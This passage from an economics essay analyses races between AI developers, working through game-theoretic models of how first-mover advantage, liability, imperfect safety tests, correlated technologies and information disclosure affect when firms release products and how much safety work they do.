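Releasing early changes a firm's payoff by E + G if the rival waits and by E/2 + G if the rival also releases early. The gain G is the same in both cases because early release raises the firm's later share by k − 1/2, from 1/2 to k against a rival that waits and from 1 − k to 1/2 against one that releases early. The first-period loss is half as large when the rival is also on the market, because the rival serves half of the customers and bears half of the expected liability. A rival's early release therefore makes a firm more willing to release early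 itself.

Three outcomes follow, depending on how G compares with the size of the loss, |E|:

- If G is above |E|, each firm releases early whatever it expects the other to do. Economists call such a choice dominant.
- If G is between |E|/2 and |E|, each firm releases early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait. Both outcomes are equilibria.
- If G is below |E|/2, waiting is dominant and nobody races.

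### A worked example

Let λ = 0.55 and ρ = δ = L = 1. Then E = 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, and G = 0.45 × (k − 0.5). The table gives one firm's payoff in each situation.

| Share k | Both release early | Both wait | Early, rival waits | Waits, rival early | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.305 | 0.045 | Both early |
| 0.7 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.215 | 0.135 | Both early, or both wait |
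| 0.6 | 0.175 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.180 | Both wait |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's dominant choice leaves both worse off. A firm earns more by releasing early whether its rival waits (0.305 against 0.225) or also releases early (0.175 against 0.045). Both therefore release early, and each earns 0.05 less than if both had waited, a loss of 22 per cent. The public fares much worse, because it faces a 55 per cent probability of a disaster that a one-period test would have reduced to zero.

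At k = 0.7, a firm no longer gains by going first when its rival waits (0.215 versus 0.225), but being left behind is still worse than racing (0.135 versus 0.175). At k = 0.6, being left behind is no longer worse than racing.

A liability rule that suits a lone firm does not stop two competing firms from releasing too early. Suppose consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firm does (C = 1) and a disaster causes society a loss of 2 (D = 2). The formula L = D/(1 + C) then gives L = 1, as in the table. Releasing early instead of waiting gives society an expected loss of 0.2 and lowers the firms' joint profit, yet at k = 0.9 both firms still do it. They do so because each ignores the loss to its rival when it takes the rival's customers.

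The risk that firms will accept is easiest to compare as odds, λ/(1 − λ). With identical technologies, a lone firm with a perfect test releases early if the odds are below 1/L. For two competing firms, early release is dominant if the odds are below [1 + δ(k − 1/2)]/L, and a race is still possible at odds up to [1 + δ(2k − 1)]/L. In the example, where L = δ = 1, these formulas give the following ranges of λ.

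| Share k | Early release is dominant | Both outcomes possible | Both firms wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one firm) | below 0.50 | – | above 0.50 |
| 0.6 | below 0.52 | 0.52 to 0.55 | above 0.55 |
| 0.7 | below 0.55 | 0.55 to 0.58 | above 0.58 |
| 0.9 | below 0.58 | 0.58 to 0.64 | above 0.64 |

With L = 100 instead of 1, a lone firm skips the test only if λ is below about 1 per cent. For competing firms at k = 0.9, early release is dominant up to 1.4 per cent, and a race is possible up to 1.8 per cent. Even a very large first-mover advantage thus makes firms accept less than twice the risk they would accept alone. If the second period counts three times as much as the first, however, these limits rise to 2.2 and 3.3 per cent. The damage from competition therefore depends heavily on how long the early lead lasts and how much the later market is worth.

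### Races that happen only because firms expect them

When racing and waiting are both equilibria, both firms earn more by waiting, but they may race anyway. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out". For part of their analysis they assume, mainly for brevity, that firms will settle on the better equilibrium. They add that without this assumption, firms race under a much wider range of conditions.

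The assumption looks optimistic in the example. At k = 0.7, a firm that releases early gains 0.04 if its rival does the same and loses 0.01 if its rival waits, so it should release early whenever it thinks its rival is more than 20 per cent likely to do so. At k = 0.65, that threshold rises to 65 per cent. Game theorists call a choice "risk-dominant" if it is the better response to an opponent who is equally likely to choose either option, and here early release is risk-dominant once k is above two-thirds. Two firms that know little about each other's plans could easily end up racing, although neither wants to.

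Executives at AI companies have described something like this situation. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement to slow down was very hard to reach.

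Firms prefer waiting together to racing together in both the prisoner's dilemma and the self-fulfilling race, so their answers do not reveal which game they are in. To distinguish the two, one could ask whether a firm would still slow down if it were certain that its rivals had already done so and could not stop it from going ahead. If so, the firms need only convince each other of their intentions; otherwise, they need an enforceable agreement. But a firm has an obvious reason to say yes whether or not it is true.

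*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more hopeful about states racing to build artificial superintelligence. It argues that they face a "trust dilemma" rather than a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side would cooperate if it were confident that the other would too. It bases this argument on how dangerous the technology is. In Choi and colleagues' model, greater danger does make a trust dilemma more likely, because it increases |E| and so makes it harder for G to exceed it. But a larger prize for the leader has the opposite effect because it increases G, so great danger alone does not rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

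The self-fulfilling race also arises outside two-period models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms adjust their speed of development continuously, and a disaster ends the profits of both. At a low hazard, racing at full speed is an equilibrium but lasting joint restraint is not. At an intermediate hazard, both are equilibria. At a high hazard, the firms no longer race at full speed regardless of the danger. This is the same three-part pattern as in the two-period model, although the firms hold back for a different reason, which is that each fears a disaster caused by the other.

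### Why similar technologies intensify the race

The calculations so far assumed identical technologies. If the risks are instead independent and k stays at 0.9, the probability that both products are safe falls from 45 to about 20 per cent, so G falls from 0.18 to 0.081. The loss from the first period is still 0.10, so early release is no longer dominant. Both firms may still release early, but only if each expects the other to.

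Similarity matters because the more alike the technologies are, the more likely it is that a firm with a safe product will face a rival with one too. If the technologies are unrelated, the rival's product is safe with a probability of only 45 per cent, so a firm with a safe product will more often than not have the second-period market to itself, whether or not it released early. If the technologies are identical, the rival's product is certain to be safe as well, and every customer the firm won early is one it would otherwise have had to share. In this example, early release becomes dominant once ρ is above about 0.19. A higher ρ strengthens the incentive to release early but does not change the loss from racing, which is 0.05 for each firm.

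*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question on one leaderboard incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated with each other than two weak models from the same company.

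*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests three causes: the companies train their models on much of the same internet text, refine them with similar human feedback, and all use the transformer architecture. The correlations probably exaggerate how alike the models are, because an event that surprises everybody makes all forecasts wrong in the same direction, even when the forecasters reasoned quite differently.

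These figures do not estimate ρ, because they measure whether two models miss the same questions, while ρ concerns whether whole products turn out to be unsafe. Two models could share many small errors while only one has the flaw that leads to a disaster. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that separately developed models may share vulnerabilities because they seem to process information in similar ways. The evidence makes a ρ of zero implausible for leading AI models, and the link between capability and shared errors suggests that ρ may be rising.

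But this effect is large only for technologies that are quite likely to be unsafe. A firm with a safe product faces a safe rival with probability 1 − λ + ρλ, which lies between 1 − λ and 1. If λ is 0.55, this probability ranges from 0.45 to 1 depending on ρ, but if λ is 0.01, it is at least 0.99 whatever ρ is. With L = 100 and k = 0.9, early release is dominant up to a risk of about 1.38 per cent, whether the technologies are unrelated or identical. When Choi and colleagues study correlation in the general version of their model, they set L and δ to 1, which restricts them to risks above one half. They are correct that homogeneous technology intensifies the race, but the effect is very small for a product with a small chance of causing a severe disaster.

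### How the result depends on the assumptions

The result depends most on the assumption that two firms on the market each bear half the liability. This is reasonable if harm grows with the number of users, as it does with crashes of driverless cars, but much less so if one malicious user with access to one model can cause the whole disaster. Each firm would then risk the full L while earning only half the profit, unless a court divided the liability for a single disaster between them.

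With that change, releasing early alongside a rival yields −0.10 at k = 0.9 and waiting yields 0.045, so the best response to a rival that releases early is now to wait. The best response to a rival that waits is still to release, which yields 0.305, so exactly one firm races. At k = 0.7 both firms wait, and the self-fulfilling race disappears. If δ = 1 and E is negative, both firms releasing early can never be an equilibrium, because the firm's first-period loss is then more than (1 − λ)/2 and G can never be more than that. The public is no safer at k = 0.9, because one untested release is enough to keep the probability of a disaster at 55 per cent.

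Price competition also weakens the incentive to race. In the main model, two firms share the market but charge as much as a monopolist would. An appendix by Choi and colleagues lets competition reduce the profit per customer from 1 to 1 − Δ whenever both firms are on the market. With perfect tests, the incentive to release early against a rival that waits becomes E + (1 − Δ)G. The incentive against a rival that releases early falls further, because the firms then compete on price in the first period as well:

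(1 − Δ)[G + (1 − λ)/2] − λL/2.

In the example with k = 0.7, the self-fulfilling race is no longer possible once competition reduces profits by 13 per cent. With k = 0.9, both firms race until the reduction reaches 32 per cent. Between 32 and 44 per cent, only one firm releases early, and above 44 per cent neither does.

If the firms still race under price competition, racing costs them more. With Δ = 0.2 and k = 0.9, each firm earns 0.085 by racing but would earn 0.18 if both waited. Its liability is as large as before, but its revenue is lower. When tests are imperfect, Choi and colleagues find that a little price competition can widen the range of conditions that produce a race to the bottom, at least for moderate values of k. Price competition reduces the firms' joint gain from early release more than it reduces each firm's incentive to release early, so there are more cases in which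 the firms release early although they would both be better off waiting.

The model also assumes that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. Acemoglu and Lensman give schools as a possible exception, because it may be impossible to stop pupils using language models once they rely on them, even if it becomes clear that they learn less. Gans finds that irreversibility gives a regulator reason to start with partial adoption.

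Irreversible harm deters competing firms only to the extent that they have to pay for it. Suppose an unsafe product goes on causing damage in the second period and its maker is liable again. With identical technologies and k = 0.9, a firm that releases early alone now expects −0.245, compared with 0.225 from waiting, so the firms stop racing. But if the first disaster bankrupts the firm, it never pays for the second period's damage. Its expected payoffs are then the same as in the original table, so it still races, and the public suffers the harm twice.

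Real firms also differ in how much they mind a disaster. Suppose one firm acts as though L were 1.2, because it has more to lose or because its managers care more about the harm, while the other still has L = 1. At k = 0.7, the cautious firm prefers to wait even if its rival releases early, since racing would give it 0.12 and waiting would give it 0.135. If the rival knows this, it waits as well, so one slightly more cautious firm is enough to rule out the self-fulfilling race.

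At k = 0.9 the less careful firm influences the cautious one instead. The less careful firm releases early whatever its rival does, which leaves the cautious firm to choose between 0.12 and 0.045. It releases early too, although it would have waited if its rival had. Choi and colleagues mention Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded because they were dissatisfied with OpenAI's approach to safety. They also cite the safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026 and wrote of constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". A strong first-mover advantage could put such pressure on a company that sincerely wanted to be careful, but so could many things inside the company.

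Finally, λ is fixed, so the firms can test their products but cannot make them safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* makes investment in safety the central decision, while Choi and colleagues leave it to future research. Their model does suggest why such investment might disappoint. With k = 0.6 in the running example, both firms wait when λ is 0.55, and each earns 0.225. If shared safety research lowers λ to 0.52, the technology becomes just safe enough that early release is dominant, and both firms release it untested. Each then earns 0.22, slightly less than before, and the probability of a disaster rises from zero to 52 per cent.

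## When firms hold back to learn from a rival's release

When a firm cannot test its own product's safety perfectly and its technology is similar to a rival's, the rival's release may be the best test available, and the rival bears the risk. Each firm would then prefer the other to go first, and sometimes both wait even though both would earn more by releasing early. A perfect test would remove this reason to wait, because each firm could find out for itself anything the rival's release would reveal.

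### An example with identical technologies

Choi and colleagues show this effect most simply with identical technologies (ρ = 1). A firm that waits while its rival releases can ignore its own test. If the rival's product proves safe, the waiting firm's product is safe too, and the firm enters with the share 1 − k. If the rival's product causes a disaster, the waiting firm stays out and incurs no loss.

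Suppose λ = k = 0.6 and δ = L = 1, and the test detects three out of four unsafe products (β = 0.75).

- If both firms release early, they share a profit of 0.4 in each period and an expected liability of 0.6. Each earns (0.8 − 0.6)/2 = 0.10.
- If one releases alone, it earns 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.04, and the firm that waits earns 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.
- If both wait, each tests its product and releases it if the test finds no fault. A disaster then follows if the technology is unsafe and at least one of the two tests misses the flaw, which has a probability of 0.6 × (1 − 0.75²), or about 0.26. Each firm earns (0.4 − 0.2625)/2, or about 0.069.

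A firm earns more by waiting whether its rival releases early (0.16 against 0.10) or waits (0.069 against 0.04). Both firms therefore wait, and each earns 31 per cent less than if both had released early. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, but now waiting is the dominant choice.

One early release is enough to avoid the loss. When the firms have identical technologies, one release reveals everything, and their joint profit is 0.20 whether one or both release early. Without a payment between them, the pioneer bears the whole risk and its rival gets most of the benefit. If the rival paid the pioneer 0.06, each would earn 0.10.

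### Too little entry for the firms, but perhaps not for society

The outcome is "insufficient entry" only in the sense that the firms would earn more jointly if they released early. The public faces a 60 per cent probability of disaster if either firm releases early and a 26 per cent probability if both wait.

Suppose again that consumers gain as much from a safe product as the firms do (C = 1). If a disaster's harm to society (D) is 2, a liability of 1 aligns the firms' joint interest with society's, and early release is worth 0.40 to society while waiting is worth 0.275. If D is 3, early release is worth −0.20 and waiting about 0.01, so the firms' reluctance to go first benefits everyone else. If D is above about 3.05, society is better off if neither firm ever releases.

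Choi and colleagues prove that if δ is below a cut-off, waiting is always better for society than early release when D is large enough. The cut-off is above 1, and in the example it is about 2.3. Above the cut-off, a large D favours early release, because the model gives a disaster in the second period δ times the weight of one in the first. This weighting seems wrong if δ is large only because the second period lasts longer, since a longer period brings in more profit but doesn't make a single disaster worse.

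### How much a rival's failure reveals

If the technologies are similar but not identical, a firm may have a clean test result and a rival whose product has just failed. In the example, a clean test lowers the probability that the firm's own product is unsafe from 60 to 27 per cent. The rival's failure raises it again, to 35 per cent if ρ is 0.2, 50 per cent if ρ is 0.5 and 74 per cent if ρ is 0.8. With L = 1, release is profitable when the probability is below 50 per cent, so the rival's failure stops the firm from releasing only if ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is below 0.5, the firm would release whatever happened to its rival, so it has no reason to wait.

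Even when ρ is above 0.5, waiting is worthwhile only if the information is worth more than the customers the firm loses by coming second. In the example, this requires ρ above 0.75. At lower values, there are two equilibria, one where both firms release early and one where both wait, and the firms could end up in the one that pays them less.

A large liability makes a firm far more sensitive to bad news. With L = 100 and λ = 1.5 per cent, a rival's failure keeps the firm off the market despite a clean test once ρ reaches about 0.024, which could happen even if the two technologies have very little in common.

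In the model, a release is unusually informative because an unsafe product always causes a disaster in its first period. Suppose an unsafe product did so only half the time. If the rival's identical product then got through the period without a disaster, the firm's estimate of the probability that the technology is unsafe would fall from 60 to 43 per cent, whereas a clean result from its own test lowers it to 27 per cent. The firm would learn more from its own test and have much less reason to let the rival go first.

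Firms may also hold back when their technologies are unrelated, hoping that the rival will fail and leave the market. Suppose λ = 0.6 and ρ = 0, the test detects 80 per cent of unsafe products, and k is only 0.51. Each firm earns 0.220 if both release early and 0.207 if both wait, but a firm that waits while its rival releases earns 0.223. Neither releases early, although both would earn more if they did. Choi and colleagues call this free-riding on the rival's exit. In this example, it occurs only when the test detects between 79 and 82 per cent of unsafe products.

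### Why a better test can make the outcome worse

When the two firms have identical technologies, a better test raises what they earn if both wait and doesn't change the other payoffs. The table keeps λ = 0.6 and δ = L = 1. Each firm always earns 0.10 if both release early.

| Test detects | Each earns if both wait | Joint profit is highest if | Outcome at k = 0.6 | Outcome at k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
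| 65% | 0.027 | at least one releases early | One releases early | Both release early |
| 75% | 0.069 | at least one releases early | Neither does | Both release early |
| 85% | 0.117 | both wait | Neither does | Both release early |
| 95% | 0.171 | both wait | Neither does | Both, or neither |

At k = 0.6, if the test is weak, the firms earn so little when both wait that one is willing to go first for a profit of 0.04. Once the test detects more than 68 per cent of unsafe products, each firm earns more than 0.04 when both wait, so neither goes first. As a result, improving the test from 65 to 70 per cent detection lowers the firms' joint profit from 0.20 to 0.094. Joint profit is higher when both wait only if the test detects more than about 82 per cent of unsafe products.

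The same improvement has a different effect at k = 0.9. Both firms release early in the first three rows. This is good for their joint profit when the test is weak, but it becomes a race to the bottom once the test detects more than 82 per cent. At about 93 per cent, the race is no longer inevitable, but the firms may still race if each expects the other to.

This is why Choi and colleagues find that greater test accuracy mostly increases a distortion at first and then reduces it. With δ = 1 and identical technologies, their formulas imply that the firms may hold back too much when accuracy β is below 1/√(2k) and may race when it is above. This threshold does not depend on liability. It is 91 per cent for k = 0.6 and 75 per cent for k = 0.9.

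The first row of the table may overstate the chance of an early release at k = 0.6. One firm goes first in that row, but it earns 0.04 while the other earns 0.16, so each firm wants the other to go first. If they cannot agree on who does and both randomise, each releases early with a probability of only 18 per cent in equilibrium, and about two times out of three neither does.

### From racing to waiting as the risk rises

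Choi and colleagues also map which problem can arise at each combination of λ and k when δ = L = 1. They label a point as a race to the bottom if some combinations of test accuracy and correlation produce one there, even though others may not. The map leaves out self-fulfilling races.

For a given k, a race to the bottom occurs when the risk λ is just above one half. As λ rises, the outcome changes to insufficient entry, and above √3 − 1 (about 0.73) there is no distortion.

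When a rival with the same technology releases early, a firm earns (1 − λ) − λ/2 if it also releases early and (1 − λ)(1 − k) if it waits and watches. These payoffs are equal when k = λ/(2 − 2λ), which is the boundary between racing and insufficient entry. The boundary is 0.61 for λ = 0.55, 0.75 for λ = 0.6 and 0.93 for λ = 0.65. A firm whose potential advantage is above the boundary follows its rival into the market at once, while a firm with a smaller advantage waits and lets the rival take the risk.

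The boundary reaches k = 1 at λ = 2/3. Above that value of λ, a larger first-mover advantage no longer changes the regime, because a firm that goes first would lose money even if it kept the entire market in both periods. It would then earn 2(1 − λ) − λ, the same as a firm without rivals, and this is negative when λ is above 2/3.

Two firms may still gain jointly from releasing early when the risk λ that a product is unsafe is slightly above two-thirds, provided their technologies differ, because two different products give two chances of a safe one. If the technologies are unrelated, the firms' expected joint profit is 1 − 2λ in the first period and 1 − λ², the probability that at least one product is safe, in the second. The sum is positive as long as λ is below √3 − 1, or about 0.73. At higher risks, early release would lose money even for firms acting together, so competing firms that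 wait are also maximizing their joint profit.

When the liability L is larger, firms hold back too much at much lower risks. With identical technologies, k = 0.6 and β = 0.75, this happens at risks between 58 and 64 per cent if L = 1, and between about 1.39 and 1.75 per cent if L = 100. Firms may therefore also hold back too much on products that are probably safe but could do great damage, though only in a narrow band of risks.

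### How waiting can turn into a race

In these examples, the firms choose once, with a fixed estimate of the risk. In *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003) let information arrive over time and find that the same two firms can first wait for each other and later race.

In their model, two firms can invest in a market that may turn out to be good or worthless. Once one invests, both learn which it is. In an example, a good market is worth 2 to a firm that invests first, 1 to a firm that follows, and 1.78 to each if they invest together. Investing costs 0.8. If p is the probability that the market is good, the leader expects a profit of 2p − 0.8. The follower expects only 0.2p, but never pays to enter a bad market.

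At p = 0.42, leading is worth 0.04 and following 0.084, so each firm hopes the other will invest first. Suppose both then receive one favourable signal from a source that is right 70 per cent of the time. This raises p to 0.63, where investing together is worth 0.32 to each firm and following only 0.13, so both invest immediately, before either knows whether the market is good. If safety tests work in a similar way, one encouraging result may abruptly end a period in which every firm seems cautious. Thijssen and colleagues also find that more accurate or more frequent signals can reduce welfare, partly because competing firms are then more likely to invest together and both lose their money in a bad market.

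*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) models investment without a first-mover advantage. A firm's profit does not depend on what others do, but firms with private information reveal some of it by investing. Each therefore waits to see whether others invest.

In a simple example, an industry is equally likely to be in a good or a bad state. Each of two firms finds an investment opportunity with a probability of 70 per cent in the good state and 30 per cent in the bad one. Investing costs 0.6 and returns 1 in the good state and nothing in the bad one. A firm with an opportunity expects to earn 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 by investing immediately. It could also wait one period, which discounts its payoff by 10 per cent, and invest only if the other firm has done so. In equilibrium, each firm with an opportunity invests immediately with a probability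 of about 78 per cent, which makes waiting worth 0.1 too. The firms therefore gain nothing from being able to watch each other.

If neither firm invests in the first period, both take this as bad news and give up. In the good state, about 11 per cent of the time, at least one firm has a profitable opportunity but neither ever invests. Ohio State University lecture notes on Chamley and Gale's paper describe this as a general feature of the model, in which delay uses up all the gains from learning. When there are many patient firms, they almost never invest too much, but they may invest too little. Adding firms to a large market doesn't help, because it only increases the number that wait.

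Chamley and Gale's firms learn from a decision to invest, not from how the investment turns out, so the comparison with a product release is imperfect. *Investment timing and learning externalities* (Décamps and Mariotti, 2004) is a closer match because its two firms consider the same project and can learn from each other's experience as well as from public news. Neither firm knows the other's investment cost, so a firm may wait in the hope that its rival has a lower cost and will go first.

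Waiting games can also lead firms to act at about the same time. *Learning and payoff externalities in an investment game* (Margaria, 2020) models two firms that learn from private signals and from each other's actions, with an advantage for the second to invest. All investments nevertheless happen at the same instant, whether or not the projects tend to succeed together. Competing firms that release products within days of each other may therefore have been waiting for one another.

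### Private test results and the winner's curse

Choi and colleagues assume that each firm keeps its test results private. A firm that sees its rival holding back cannot tell whether the rival is being careful or has found a fault they share. Publishing the results would remove this doubt, but it would not necessarily slow the race.

*Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) studies firms that compete to be first with the same project. The project is either good or bad, and only the first firm to invest in a good project earns anything. While they wait, firms run separate tests that may reveal that the project is bad. A bad result becomes public with some probability. If it doesn't, the firm that ran the test quietly drops out.

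When test results are private, a firm that wins the race has reason to worry, because its rivals may have stayed out after finding a fault. Economists call this the winner's curse. To protect itself, a firm tests for longer before investing. Disclosing results removes the curse and lets firms learn from each other's tests, so they become confident sooner and invest earlier.

Suppose two firms think the project is equally likely to be good or bad, a good project returns 1 for an investment of 0.7, and each firm's test uncovers a bad project at a rate of 0.8 a year. If they disclose every failure, they invest after 0.53 years. If they disclose none, neither invests before 1.06 years, and they may wait much longer. With a discount rate of 10 per cent, a firm without rivals would wait about 3.8 years. Secrecy slows the race but undoes only a small part of the effect of competition.

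Disclosure does not reduce the share of bad projects that go ahead, which in the example is 43 per cent with or without it. In both cases, competition pushes the firms to invest when they are just 70 per cent confident, the point at which expected profit is zero. Two cooperating firms that shared their results would wait 2.3 years and be more than 97 per cent confident before investing. Sharing information is valuable to them because they have no need to hurry.

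A regulator that gives failures more weight than the firms do may even prefer secrecy. If a failure does society more than 2.3 times as much harm as a success does good, a project launched at 70 per cent confidence produces a loss on average, and that loss is smaller in present value if the launch comes later. But this argument depends on the winner taking everything. Bobtcheff and colleagues also consider a race in which the second firm earns something and one firm discloses more than the other. Stricter disclosure rules for both firms can then raise welfare if competition is mild, but may lower it if competition is severe. They conclude that a regulator should reduce the advantage of winning before promoting transparency.

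Firms also have a reason to keep failures to themselves. If one firm in the example discloses everything and the other discloses nothing, the secretive firm learns from both sets of tests. It expects to earn 0.086 if the firms do not discount the future, while the open firm earns nothing. A firm that chooses openness on its own would therefore strengthen its competitor.

### Learning from rivals' failures in practice

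Pharmaceutical companies must report the results of their clinical trials, so their rivals can see when a drug fails. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger that found companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival using similar technology dropped out. A rival's exit also gives a company a reason to continue, because it is less likely to be beaten to market, so the companies that quit apparently took the failure as a warning about their own drug.

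Others learned from the failures of the de Havilland Comet, which became the first jet airliner in regular passenger service in May 1952. Two Comets broke up in flight, in January and April 1954, and airlines stopped flying the model. British investigators put a complete fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it burst. They traced the accidents to metal fatigue around openings in the cabin.

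De Havilland had tested a section of the cabin for fatigue, and it had survived many thousands of pressure cycles. But engineers had earlier subjected that section to a higher pressure, which strengthened the metal at its weak points. The test therefore overstated how long the cabin would last and missed a flaw that passenger flights later revealed.

In April 1952, before de Havilland's Comet had carried a paying passenger, Boeing decided to build the jet prototype that led to the 707. It flew the prototype in July 1954, before investigators had published their findings on the Comet. Although the 707 didn't enter service until October 1958, these earlier dates don't fit the account people sometimes give of Boeing as a patient follower that let de Havilland make the mistakes. The swept wings and the engines hung beneath them came from Boeing's own work on jet bombers.

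Boeing could still use the findings in the production aircraft, which had a thicker skin than the Comet and reinforcements to stop cracks from spreading. It is uncertain how much of this design came from the Comet findings, because Boeing's engineers already knew about fatigue. Boeing also benefited because its rival was off the market. The redesigned Comet began transatlantic service in October 1958, only about three weeks before the 707, so de Havilland had lost nearly all of its lead.

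## Trading safety work for speed

Up to now, the firms could test a technology but not change the chance that it was unsafe. A developer can also save time by doing less safety work, which makes the product more dangerous. A first-mover advantage may therefore affect how safe a product is as well as how early it arrives.

### How careful the leader can afford to be

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, finishes first. The winner's technology succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The loser never finishes, so its precautions don't affect the risk of disaster.

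A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Two firms can have high enmity in this sense without any ill will. If the winner takes a share k of a market and the loser takes the rest, the loser earns (1 − k)/k for every 1 that the winner earns. Setting this equal to 1 − e gives e = (2k − 1)/k, so an advantage of k = 2/3 gives e = 0.5.

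Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader wins with safety s, the second team expects s(1 − e). To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and this is also roughly what it then expects to earn. Overtaking pays if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), which means s > Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or takes complete precautions if Δ is at least as large as e.

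A leader that is more careful than its lead allows can make disaster more likely. With capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, which is its lead of 0.3 divided by the enmity, and the probability of disaster is 40 per cent. The second team then expects a utility of 0.3 whether it loses or barely overtakes. If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the second team would expect 0.4 from losing and almost 0.5 from overtaking. It would therefore overtake, and the probability of disaster would rise to just over 50 per cent.

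| Share k | Enmity e | Disaster probability with a lead of 0.3 | Disaster probability with a lead of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 10% | 70% |
| 0.667 | 0.5 | 40% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 60% | 87% |
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 90% |

When the lead is small, even a modest first-mover advantage causes most of the loss in safety work, much as it caused most of the shift in release dates in Qi's model.

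These teams lose only the prize if they cause a disaster. Suppose the team responsible must also pay a liability of L, measured in units of the winner's prize. The leader can then take complete precautions and still win if L is at least e/Δ − 1. For e = 0.5, L must be at least two-thirds of the prize when the lead is 0.3, and at least four times the prize when the lead is 0.1. If the teams are level, no finite liability is enough.

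### Why more information can raise the danger

In the race studied by Bobtcheff and colleagues, firms that disclosed failed tests invested earlier. Armstrong and colleagues find a related problem with information about capability. In their model, each team's capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. When μ is larger, the result depends more on capability and a team gains less by skipping precautions.

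For two teams, the equilibrium safety level, which can never exceed 1, depends on what they know:

- If no team knows any capability, not even its own, both choose μ/(2e).
- If each knows only its own capability, x, it chooses x/(1 + e).
- If both know both capabilities, the leader chooses Δ/e.

Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of disaster.

| μ | Enmity e | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows |
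|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 10 | 1 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The second row shows most clearly why ignorance helps. For each percentage point of safety that a team with no information gives up, its chance of winning rises by half a point, but its technology becomes a point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. At complete safety these effects cancel out, so neither team cuts safety. If the teams then learn that their capabilities are far apart, they cannot become any safer. If they learn that they are close, each sees that a small cut could decide the race.

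When each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks. A weak team wins only if its rival is weak too, which becomes rare as μ grows. When all capabilities are public, two very capable teams still endanger each other if their capabilities are close. This is why public knowledge is much worse in the third row. In the last row, where capability matters little and enmity is moderate, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, though ignorance is still safest.

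In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capability because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers can now compare their released models on public tests, so for those models they are probably closer to the right-hand column.

### Leaders, laggards and safer technology

A team that is behind can't cause a disaster in that model, because the leader always wins. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), the laggard can win too. The paper is about two states racing for a military or political advantage, but firms face a similar choice. Each side's technical knowledge grows partly by luck, so the laggard may catch up. In every period, each side can wait or use the technology. If it acts, it can build the most powerful version its knowledge allows, or a weaker one it understands better.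 The powerful version is more likely to win and more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up. A close race is then more dangerous than a lopsided one, as Armstrong and colleagues found. But if enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will risk using a version it does not fully understand while still behind, and the danger falls once it catches up.

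Stafford and colleagues compare rival developers to runners near the end of a race. Runners who are level are unlikely to cheat if they might be caught, and a runner who is far behind gives up. A runner slightly behind can still win, but only by cheating. A leader who sees this may also act sooner, partly to stop the laggard from using something worse. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who were behind also tended more towards unsafe choices.

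The choice also depends on how steep the trade-off is between safety and performance. Stafford and colleagues find that making a powerful technology safer can increase the danger, because the added safety encourages people to use it. They call this risk compensation.

Suppose a firm can release a cautious version with a 2 per cent risk of disaster or a powerful version with a 20 per cent risk. If no disaster occurs, the cautious version wins 40 per cent of the time and the powerful one 60 per cent. Winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −1. The cautious version is worth 0.98 × 0.4 − 0.02 = 0.37 and the powerful one 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.28, so the firm chooses the cautious version. If safety research then halves the powerful version's risk, that version is worth 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.44, so the firm switches to it and the probability of disaster rises from 2 to 10 per cent. The public is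 better off than at the start only if further research brings the powerful version's risk below 2 per cent.

Greater enmity reverses this result. If losing costs the firm 0.5, it chooses the powerful version even at a 20 per cent risk (0.12 against 0.08), so halving that risk makes everyone safer. Stafford and colleagues likewise find that safety advances are more likely to reduce the danger when enmity is high. In their model, though, greater enmity itself either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

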